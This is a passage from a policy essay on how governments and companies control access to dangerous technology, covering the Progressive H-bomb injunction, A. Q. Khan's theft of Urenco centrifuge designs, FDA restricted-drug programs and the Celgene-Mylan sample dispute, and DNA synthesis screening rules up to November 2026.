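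In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused in a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He reasoned that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read them. He also thought that newspaper articles had only speculated about ideas that Morland explained accurately and in full. Official confirmation is indeed worth more than a rumor, but the government had come close to confirming Morland's guess by suing. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it.

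Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a senator a long letter on the same subject and sent copies to newspapers. The government took one student paper, the *Daily Californian*, to court, but a Madison newspaper printed the letter in full on September 16, according to The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped its case the next day. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on October 1, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

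No higher court therefore ruled on whether the government can suppress Restricted Data that a private person has worked out from public sources. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that had benefited from it would be unlikely to say so. The case does show that an injunction against one publisher is of little use once others can work out the same thing. Officials would have had to find and silence every capable hobbyist, and the rest would have learned from each attempt that they were on the right track.

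### The theft from Urenco

For most countries, enriching uranium is harder than learning how a bomb works. It requires special plants, and governments can restrict the equipment as well as the information. Urenco, a consortium founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany in the early 1970s, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that spin at very high speed. In 2013 its owners were the British and Dutch governments and two private German utilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013).

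Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked between 1972 and 1975 for an Amsterdam firm that did research for Urenco. A secret Dutch government report found that he had been able to copy an advanced centrifuge design there, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power. The government published a more cautious version, quoted in the website's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, in which the investigators had not conclusively proved that he took secret data but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained the technology through him.

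The Dutch authorities suspected Khan early. Ruud Lubbers, minister of economic affairs in 1975, later said he learned of Khan's spying that year. According to Dawn, he claimed that the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. This is one politician's recollection, and it helps excuse the Dutch for not arresting Khan. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 and did not return. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but a higher court overturned the verdict.

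Britain was a partner in Urenco, but its government did not hear of the breach for years. In January 1980 a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, why the Dutch had waited four years to report it. She replied that she could not discuss the findings of a report she had received in confidence, according to Hansard (1980).

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, Dutch officials told parliament in January 2004 that centrifuge technology from the uranium enrichment company Urenco appeared to have reached Libya and North Korea. The officials did not accuse Urenco of wrongdoing. In early February the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

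The theft shows that any system of trusted access depends on vetting every employee and subcontractor successfully, because one person can copy a design that nobody can then take back. State ownership of much of Urenco did not prevent the theft, and the governments' wish to avoid embarrassment probably helped to hide it. A private owner would also have been tempted to hide it, to protect its reputation.

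Even with the designs, Pakistan could not build a bomb until Khan had set up a network of suppliers to buy precise parts and materials from companies abroad. This took years and gave other governments opportunities to interfere. Controls on equipment can therefore slow a country down after controls on information have failed, but they are much less useful for a technology that anyone can reproduce from a file.

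### Private enrichment in 2025 and 2026

The last government-owned enrichment plant in the United States, in Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013. Private companies are now preparing to enrich uranium on and beside the site, with the government as regulator, landlord and customer.

On November 30, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing work in 1975, licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build a $1.76 billion plant in Paducah. The license is the first for a new American enrichment plant in nearly 15 years, according to WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026). The plant will use Silex Systems' process, which was developed privately and which the government classified. Silex owns 51 percent of Global Laser Enrichment. The plant will start with waste uranium that the Department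 of Energy has stored at Paducah.

Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports that the license allows the company to enrich uranium only up to 8 percent. Weapons normally need a far higher level. The license does not require the company to build anything, and the company has not yet made its final investment decision. According to the NRC, the company's 2012 license for a plant in North Carolina ended in 2021. The company had operated only a test facility there.

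In March 2026 the NRC invited people outside the company to request a hearing on the application (NRC, 2026). An environmental group and several residents also sued, arguing that the plant's environmental impact had been improperly reviewed, but a court dismissed the case. The NRC finished its review two months early. Critics could at least challenge a public decision backed by a published assessment, whereas KMS could only ask the AEC to reconsider.

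General Matter, a California startup with ties to the investor Peter Thiel, plans a $1.5 billion plant on government land at Paducah. The NRC accepted its application for review in October 2026, according to WKMS's *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter's uranium enrichment operation* (2026). The company calls the plant the country's first privately funded enrichment project, although the Department of Energy had awarded the company $900 million in January. A subsidiary of Centrus Energy and the American arm of the French company Orano each received the same amount, as Nuclear News' *DOE awards $2.7B for HALEU and LEU enrichment* (2026) reported. General Matter hopes to be fully operational in 2029 and plans to ask the NRC next year for permission to make a more concentrated fuel for new types of reactor.

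Urenco already runs a large plant in New Mexico. In September 2025 the NRC authorized it to enrich uranium up to 10 percent, according to ANS's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent* (2025). In August 2026 Urenco began an expansion that should raise the plant's capacity by nearly half.

Supporters of these projects often point to dependence on foreign suppliers. The American share of world enrichment fell from 64 percent in 1985 to less than 1 percent in 2024, while Russia's rose to 43 percent, according to Nuclear News' *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026). The American share must be based on who owns the plants, because Urenco's plant in New Mexico has about a quarter of the company's worldwide capacity. For fuel supply, the plant's location may matter more than its owner. Its European owners still need the NRC's permission to enrich uranium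 there, and they cannot raise the enrichment level above the licensed limit.

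## Drug makers' control over dangerous medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the manufacturers of some dangerous medicines control access to them, whereas nuclear regulators decide for themselves which companies may enrich uranium. The FDA approves such a drug on condition that the company sells it only through a restricted program, which may register the doctors who prescribe the drug, the pharmacies that dispense it and the patients who take it. The FDA first used its rules on restricted distribution this way in 1998, for thalidomide.

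### Thalidomide

Drug companies sold thalidomide in the 1950s as a treatment for morning sickness. Before they withdrew it, it killed some of the fetuses exposed to it and left thousands of children with severe birth defects. A single dose can be enough to cause this damage. The FDA had doubts about the drug's safety and had never approved it.

Thalidomide later proved useful against other diseases. In the 1990s Celgene, a New Jersey company, applied to sell it under the name Thalomid for the disfiguring skin lesions that leprosy can cause. The FDA sponsored workshops on the application that included associations of thalidomide victims, and approved the drug in July 1998. In 2006 it approved Thalomid for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. By then Celgene was selling a related drug, Revlimid, under similar restrictions.

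Celgene (2014) described in a court filing how the Thalomid program worked at that time. Before prescribing the drug to a woman with myeloma, a doctor had to complete training and become certified. He then explained the risks to the patient, gave her a pregnancy test and provided contraception. She signed a form acknowledging the danger and promising to return any unused capsules. The doctor reported her test result to Celgene, assigned her to a risk category and completed a survey meant to pick up warning signs, such as an overdue pregnancy test. He received an authorization number for the prescription only after these steps were complete.

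The pharmacist, who also needed certification, could not fill a prescription without that number. She had to get a second code from Celgene, go through a checklist on the patient's risk category and explain the dangers again. She could dispense at most a 28-day supply, with no refills, so a patient on continuous treatment needed about 13 prescriptions a year. Celgene kept the database of certified doctors, monitored what pharmacies dispensed, audited the system and reported to the FDA on how well it worked.

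The best evidence for these precautions is what happened when companies sold thalidomide without them. It is much harder to measure how many birth defects the program has prevented, because the drug was never on general sale in the United States, so there is no earlier period to compare. The program also burdens patients. A woman with cancer has to give a drug company information about her pregnancy tests, and a late form can delay her treatment. That burden seems reasonable for a drug that can cause birth defects with a single dose, but it is harder to justify for drugs whose dangers doctors can detect in time.

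### The 2007 law

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require such programs, which the law calls Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies, or REMS. The FDA can require one when it considers it necessary for a drug's benefits to outweigh its risks. Some require little, but the strictest, including Celgene's, contain what the law calls "elements to assure safe use", such as certifying pharmacies. The FDA treated Celgene's existing thalidomide program as an approved REMS.

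A restricted program can widen access as well as narrow it. It lets the FDA approve drugs that it might otherwise have delayed or kept off the market, according to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official quoted in the book, said the agency first had to conclude that ordinary labeling and the usual reporting of side effects would not be enough.

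According to RAPS, the law also requires the FDA to ask an advisory committee at least once a year about one or more of the strictly controlled drugs, including whether the restrictions are unduly burdensome. Because the FDA can meet this requirement with one drug a year, the restrictions on any particular drug could go a long time without review.

Congress foresaw that a company might use its program against competitors. One clause forbids the maker of a restricted drug to use these safety elements to "block or delay approval" of a generic version, a cheaper copy by another manufacturer. But the law did not require the maker to sell anything to the company developing the copy. According to the Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), a trade group for generic manufacturers, the version first introduced in the House required makers to sell samples at fair market value, and the Senate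 passed a similar requirement in 2012, but neither requirement became law.

### Clozapine

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs had not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can catch it early. Each manufacturer kept its own registry of patients until a single shared program replaced the registries, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Under that program, the prescriber had to report a patient's blood count before a pharmacy could dispense the drug.

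This protected patients who might otherwise have missed a test, but a missing or misread result could interrupt treatment for a serious mental illness. The cutoff for a safe blood count caused particular trouble because the standard for a normal count came from white populations, and Black people on average have lower counts of these cells. A clinician named Weiden, quoted in Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine*, said that patients often had to stop clozapine abruptly because counts that were normal for them were mistaken for dangerous ones. He thought this was one reason for the large ethnic differences in who received the drug.

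After a long campaign against the clozapine REMS program, an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 to end it. According to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025), the agency announced in February 2025 that it would no longer expect people to take part. It formally removed the program on June 13.

FDA (2025) explains that the drug still carries a risk of neutropenia, which is highest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero, so doctors should keep testing patients' blood. But doctors knew more about the risk than they had in 1989, and had better training and guidelines. The agency had reviewed 20 years of data from several health systems, including studies of how often doctors tested their patients. It concluded that a warning on the label and a guide for patients were now enough, and that ending the program should improve access. Patients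 and caregivers had told the committee that the program sometimes kept them from getting the drug.

Those studies helped the FDA decide whether the program was still necessary. They don't show how many lives it saved, since the makers had registered patients for years and doctors' habits improved over the same period. The FDA will have to see whether testing continues now that pharmacies no longer need the results. Even so, the agency ended the restriction while the danger remained, based on public evidence and after hearing from the people affected. The manufacturers could not have kept the program by insisting that it was necessary.

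### The dispute over samples

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that its version contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. It does not have to repeat the original clinical trials, but it needs samples of the brand-name drug to test its version against. Generic companies normally buy these samples from a wholesaler. If the drug is in a restricted program, wholesalers may be unable to sell it to generic companies, which then have to ask the brand-name company, even though that company stands to lose sales if the generic succeeds.

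Mylan, a generic manufacturer, began work on a copy of Celgene's Thalomid in 2003 and sued Celgene in 2014. The federal district court set out Mylan's account in *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation* (2014). Mylan first asked for samples through an intermediary in October 2004. Celgene eventually replied that it did not deal with intermediaries. When Mylan wrote directly, Celgene said it needed the FDA's agreement. Mylan sent the FDA detailed plans for its studies in May 2007, and the agency found them acceptable that September.

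In January 2008 Celgene refused again, this time citing concerns "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight". It asked Mylan for ten categories of information, including its insurance and its record of complying with FDA rules. The two companies spent four months on a confidentiality agreement and then eight months on the terms under which Mylan would cover Celgene's legal liability. Celgene asked for more material in October 2008 and again in June 2009, when Mylan gave up on Thalomid. In July 2013 the FDA approved Mylan's plans for Revlimid. Celgene responded to Mylan's next request by asking for eight more categories of information.

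Celgene caused only part of the delay. Mylan submitted its detailed plans sixteen months after it first approached the FDA. But after the FDA had judged whether the studies were safe, Celgene added its own conditions. The FDA could permit Celgene to sell the samples but had no power to order the sale.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had sided with the generic companies on the legal question in an earlier case about the drug maker Actelion. It argued that the law on generics could not work as Congress intended if generic companies could not get samples, and had voted four to none to file that brief (FTC 2013). It repeated the argument in Mylan's case in June 2014, in *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae*. The FTC argued that a company with a monopoly may usually refuse to deal with a rival, but may break the law if it gives up profitable sales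 simply to keep the rival out. Mylan had offered the full retail price and said that Celgene supplied the drugs to research organizations that did not compete with Celgene. The FTC did not claim that Celgene had broken the law, and accepted that it might have a legitimate reason for refusing. At that point, the FTC had brought no enforcement action of its own over restricted drugs.

Delaying a generic can cost patients and insurers a great deal. According to the FTC, the first generic usually sells for 20 to 30 percent less than the brand, and once several compete, the discount can reach 85 percent or more. In a study of 5.6 million prescriptions from 2009 that the FTC cited, patients and insurers together paid an average of $207.75 per prescription for brand-name drugs with no generic and $44.57 for generics. These are different drugs, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a missing generic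 costs. The total cost of refused samples is harder to estimate, because patents might have kept many of the generics off the market anyway.

### Celgene's defense

Celgene had a serious safety argument. If a woman in Mylan's study had become pregnant, the drug could have killed or deformed the fetus. Celgene might then have faced lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the loss of FDA approval for a drug that cancer patients depended on. Celgene also said that it had sold Thalomid to other generic companies once the FDA agreed and they had met Celgene's conditions, but that Mylan had stopped answering reasonable questions about insurance.

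Celgene also argued that competition law gave it no duty to help a rival, even if its refusal had nothing to do with safety. It pointed out that Congress had twice considered requiring companies to sell samples and had not done so. Celgene also held patents on both drugs, and expected the last of them to expire in 2023 for Thalomid and 2027 for Revlimid. It said Mylan could not show that it could ever have entered the market lawfully.

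The patents might have prevented Mylan from selling its copy until they expired, but they did not justify delaying its tests. Congress had expressly allowed generic companies to test patented drugs before the patents expired, so that they could be ready to compete. A company can also refuse samples indefinitely, whereas a patent ends on a known date.

The FDA required Celgene to control distribution strictly, and some of Celgene's patents covered the safety program it used to do this. Another generic company, Natco, had conceded that it infringed some of those patents. The Stationers' Company had likewise used its search powers to protect its members' sales, and critics now accuse AI companies of using safety restrictions to protect their market position.

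Celgene's caution also looks less consistent given how it allegedly sold the drugs. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Attorney General Announces Medicaid Settlement with Celgene Corporation* (2017) reports that the company agreed that year to pay $280 million to settle claims that it had promoted Thalomid and Revlimid for uses the FDA had not approved and had paid kickbacks to get doctors to prescribe them. This does not prove that the safety concerns were insincere, since those patients would still have been in the restricted program, but it suggests that Celgene was more willing to accept the risks of wider use when it profited.

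Judge Esther Salas let Mylan's monopolization claim against Celgene go ahead in December 2014. She dismissed a separate claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors, because nothing suggested that the distributors shared Celgene's aim or knew of it. Four years later she refused to decide the case for Celgene without a trial, according to Mylan's lawyers at Saiber (2018). In July 2019 Celgene settled with Mylan for $62 million and agreed to pay another $55 million in a related class action, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). Celgene was about to merge with Bristol-Myers Squibb at the time.

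No court therefore decided whether Celgene had refused for safety or for profit. Two earlier lawsuits over samples had also ended in settlements, according to FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015). In June 2024, the New Jersey court dismissed a later complaint by purchasers of Celgene's two drugs, a ruling cited in Sanofi's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

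### The CREATES Act

In December 2019 Congress gave generic companies a more direct remedy, the CREATES Act. A generic company that wants samples of a strictly controlled drug first asks the FDA for an authorization. It can then sue if the brand company will not sell it enough of the drug on reasonable market terms. If it wins, the court orders the sale and makes the brand company pay the generic company's legal costs. The court may also add a financial penalty, according to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*. Covington's *CREATES Act Becomes Law* (2020) notes that a brand company has a defense if, when it received the request, it was not making or marketing the drug and had no access to stock.

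Under the Act, a generic company no longer has to prove that a refusal was an abuse of monopoly power. The brand company still runs the program through which patients get the drug, but the FDA now decides whether a competitor can handle the samples safely, which Celgene had been able to decide for itself. This division is sensible because the FDA has the expertise to judge the danger and does not lose sales when a generic appears. The brand company can still negotiate commercial terms, within limits that a court can enforce.

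The remedy was slow to become usable. The FDA did not publish guidance on how to get an authorization until September 2022, nearly three years after the Act passed, according to AgencyIQ's *Behind schedule, FDA releases guidance describing process for obtaining access*. The agency also took down its public list of drugs whose makers had prompted inquiries about access to samples, saying that the list had served its purpose and that complaints should now go to the companies and the courts.

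Without that list, outsiders have less evidence for judging whether refusals have become rarer. The number of lawsuits would not settle the question either. There could be few because the Act works well and brand companies sell samples, expecting to lose in court, or because generic companies find the process too slow or expensive.

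## DNA synthesis companies that screen their customers

Companies that make DNA to order often check both what a customer wants to buy and who the customer is. They began screening without any legal duty, unlike drug makers, which run their restricted programs because the FDA requires it. Several of the largest DNA companies agreed on common rules in 2009, and the US government then issued similar voluntary guidance. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen.

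### What the companies sell

DNA carries genetic instructions in the order of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A customer sends a company the sequence she wants, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Many orders are for oligonucleotides, short single strands that laboratories use in routine work. Others are for whole genes, which researchers use to develop vaccines and medicines. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA itself.

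Scientists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses so that others can study them. For a long time that seemed fairly safe, because anyone who wanted to grow a virus needed a sample of it. In 2002 a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that biologists were not surprised, since researchers had made poliovirus from copied DNA two decades earlier. But policymakers took notice, because the new work had not started from live virus. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, told The New York Times that he meant the work as a warning about terrorism.

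Experts disagree about how much suppliers of DNA add to the danger. Some argued that making a working virus takes practical skill that a novice cannot get from a published paper, and that a capable attacker has other ways to obtain a pathogen. Even so, a supplier is in a good position to intervene, because it can refuse to make the DNA even when the sequence has been published and can no longer be withdrawn.

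### How screening works

Suppose a university laboratory wants to develop a test for a dangerous virus and orders one of its genes. The supplier's software compares the sequence, and the protein it encodes, with databases of known organisms. The gene matches a virus on a government list of regulated pathogens, so the software flags the order and an expert reviews it. Under the protocol that the largest companies adopted in 2009, the expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it.

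The company also asks the customer for a name, an institution and a shipping address, and compares the name with official lists of people it may not sell to. Because this gene comes from a regulated virus, the company independently verifies the laboratory's identity and asks what the gene is for. The laboratory will probably get its gene after a delay. If a customer cannot explain an order and the company remains worried, US guidance advises the company to contact the FBI. Companies keep records of their checks for eight years, which matches the time limit for prosecution under one of the US laws on biological weapons.

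Customers may not want outsiders to see their orders, because a sequence can reveal what product they are developing. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from reading the list to find out which sequences are dangerous.

### How the companies took on the task

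Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen its orders. After the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all orders and creating a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious ones.

Congress also acted that year, but only on smallpox, making it a crime to synthesize the virus without authorization, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they could help commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

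In June 2006 *The Guardian* revealed that one of its reporters had used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, and the reporter had consulted scientists to make sure it was as harmless as possible. The article still showed that many suppliers screened orders only some of the time or not at all. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices and to influence regulation before an accident or attack led to more laws like the one on smallpox. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

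A group of German companies then drafted a code of conduct that required human experts to review matches. In 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a cheaper method in which software alone would check orders against a preselected, continually updated list of worrying sequences. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method would catch less than the checks many firms already ran, and its supporters withdrew it within months.

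In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes, according to the trade publication GEN. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founders' announcement, promised that members would screen the complete sequence of every gene order. Their protocol also required expert review.

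The Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance eight days after the consortium's launch and a final version in October 2010. Officials had been working on it since 2007. They preferred voluntary guidance because they could revise it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. The IGSC found the draft largely consistent with its own protocol. Some people in the industry thought the final version set a lower standard than the one companies already met.

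During the public consultation, some people asked for a way to appeal when a company refused an order. The department declined, reasoning that companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. That reasoning suits an ordinary seller, but companies that made most of the world's synthetic genes had just agreed on common grounds for refusal, so a customer refused by one might expect the same answer from the rest. The customer could still try a supplier outside the consortium, which reduced the harm from mistaken refusals but also made correct refusals less effective at stopping dangerous customers.

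### What screening costs

Expert review is the expensive part of screening. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so software flags many harmless orders, and an expert has to check each one. The price of synthetic DNA was falling quickly when the companies were writing their codes of conduct, which left less revenue to pay for these reviews.

A company that screens its customers pays for the screening itself, but everyone benefits from the added safety, including its competitors. Like each of Ostrom's herders, it would gain by leaving the restraint to others. A customer with a harmless order can get the same molecule from a supplier that doesn't screen, and probably sooner, so a company that screens can lose honest customers as well as dangerous ones.

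Companies still had reasons to screen. If an attacker used DNA from one supplier, the public might blame the whole industry, and the supplier could face lawsuits. These reasons are strongest for large, well-known companies. A small supplier with few assets has less to lose and must spread the cost of reviewing orders over fewer sales.

Free software has reduced the cost of screening. Companies can use SecureDNA or a tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that launched in 2024. But they still need staff to verify customers, for example by calling a university to ask whether a customer works there.

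### How well the voluntary system has worked

Voluntary screening spread widely among large suppliers. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers were following the US guidance. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (EBRC, 2022) reports that the IGSC had grown to 23 members by 2022. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

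Worldwide coverage looks much worse. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known suppliers, of which only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and a count of companies gives a tiny supplier as much weight as a very large one. These caveats are less reassuring than they would be in most industries, because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

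The quality of screening is also uncertain. New IGSC members had to show that they could screen, but as of 2022 the consortium did not require them to show it again. Companies have also kept their own lists of worrying sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could therefore try one company after another until one accepted the order. Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, since people who expect a refusal may never place an order.

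Independent tests would help, but publishing detailed results could help attackers find suppliers with weak screening. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on the problem. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants public disclosures to stay vague enough to make finding a careless supplier difficult. This is sensible, but it means the public cannot rely on published results to check these gatekeepers. Someone independent has to see the detailed results, and a voluntary association of suppliers is poorly placed to check its own members.

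### Horsepox and legitimate customers

In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues published a paper describing how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox was not regulated, but it is closely related to smallpox. Scientists had thought viruses of this family were too large and complicated to make this way. The same approach would probably work for smallpox, which no longer exists outside laboratories.

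Screening was not designed to stop an order like this. Evans was an established scientist, and the virus he wanted was not on any list. The department had decided in 2010 to limit its guidance to regulated organisms, partly because scientists could not reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. Covering other organisms would also have been legally odd, because a company would be refusing to supply the DNA of a virus that customers could lawfully acquire whole.

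Whether anyone should have done the experiment is a harder question, and a supplier is badly placed to answer it. A company can find out whether a customer works at a university, but it usually cannot judge whether a project's medical value outweighs the danger of publishing the method, and it has a financial interest in deciding that it does. Universities and funding agencies are better able to make that decision, and they can make it before the researchers order anything.

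Suppliers mostly rely on a customer's institution as evidence of good intentions. Since 2017 IGSC members have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, nonprofit and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. One member, Elegen, goes further and promises in *Your Sequence Information is Secure and Confidential* to verify that every customer is "a legitimate scientist". The test is practical but disadvantages capable people who work alone, though the 2010 guidance suggested that they could provide references. An employer's good name also doesn't guarantee an employee's conduct, as Urenco learned from A. Q. Khan.

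### Letting a third party decide

A Microsoft-led study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025, found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

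Publishing all the data would have let other scientists check the results and improve their own software, but it might also have helped someone evade screening. The researchers published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS. Scientists who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it could be, and successful applicants sign an agreement on its use before receiving it. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

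In 1940, Gregory Breit's committee of physicists had likewise let a limited number of scientists read papers that it kept from the public. But Microsoft, which led the research, gave up the decision about who could see the data. It therefore cannot refuse a competitor access or favor a partner, as Celgene could when it alone decided whether Mylan got its samples.

IBBIS has interests of its own too. Microsoft paid it to look after the data, and some applicants may be developing alternatives to IBBIS's own screening tool, although IBBIS has little to gain by turning them away because it distributes the tool for free. It also has no public mandate, and its authority rests on its expertise and the researchers' decision to trust it. That may be enough for controlling access to a small set of research data that few people need. Controlling access to DNA itself would need a stronger basis, because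 refusals would affect many more people.

### From guidance to binding rules

In 2006, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and suggested that federal money go only to researchers who used compliant suppliers. The White House adopted the funding condition in April 2024 with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework was to take effect in two stages, in April 2025 and October 2026. The second stage would require suppliers to check shorter sequences and to look for harmful functions as well as matches to listed organisms.

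President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. On May 5 he signed an order on biological research that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

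The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime suppliers could not be sure what the government expected of them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out on October 2 that the stricter stage of the old framework would begin in eleven days, but the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

The new policy appeared on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main changes. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute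 of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the suppliers. A new benchtop synthesizer must not run a job until a verified screening system has authorized it, except offline under limited conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

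The company still decides whether to fill an order, but a public agency now sets the standard and checks whether the company meets it. This fixes the worst weakness of the voluntary system, in which suppliers vouched for themselves. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford who had advised the *Guardian* reporter in 2006, called the change real progress, though he doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, also quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that it does not cover privately funded customers and may miss orders split among several suppliers. Gronvall worried about benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to replace or buy back.

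Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on January 29. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, and it provides for audits and fines of up to $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31. Both bills went to committee, and Congress had passed neither as of mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own bills.

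In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. The proposal also covers benchtop equipment and would create an advisory group on biosecurity, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

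Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 but does not enforce it. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that in August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make suppliers check their customers and report suspicious requests. China has no national screening policy, although about 34 percent of the world's suppliers are there, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Some of the largest Chinese companies, including BGI, belong to the IGSC and say that they screen.

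### Companies that ask for regulation

The American biotechnology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills to regulate screening, and NTI reports that major US suppliers support rules for the entire American market. Their commercial argument is that a universal requirement would keep suppliers that pay for screening from losing orders to those that don't. The new federal policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. It helps them compete for federally funded customers, but a supplier that sells only to private customers can still save money by not screening.

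The companies would also gain from the rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents this as an advantage of the legislation, because suppliers that meet the standard would keep access to the world's largest market and others would lose it. The Stationers' Company similarly told the government that everyone would be safer if only known men could print. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so regulation could protect them from new competitors.

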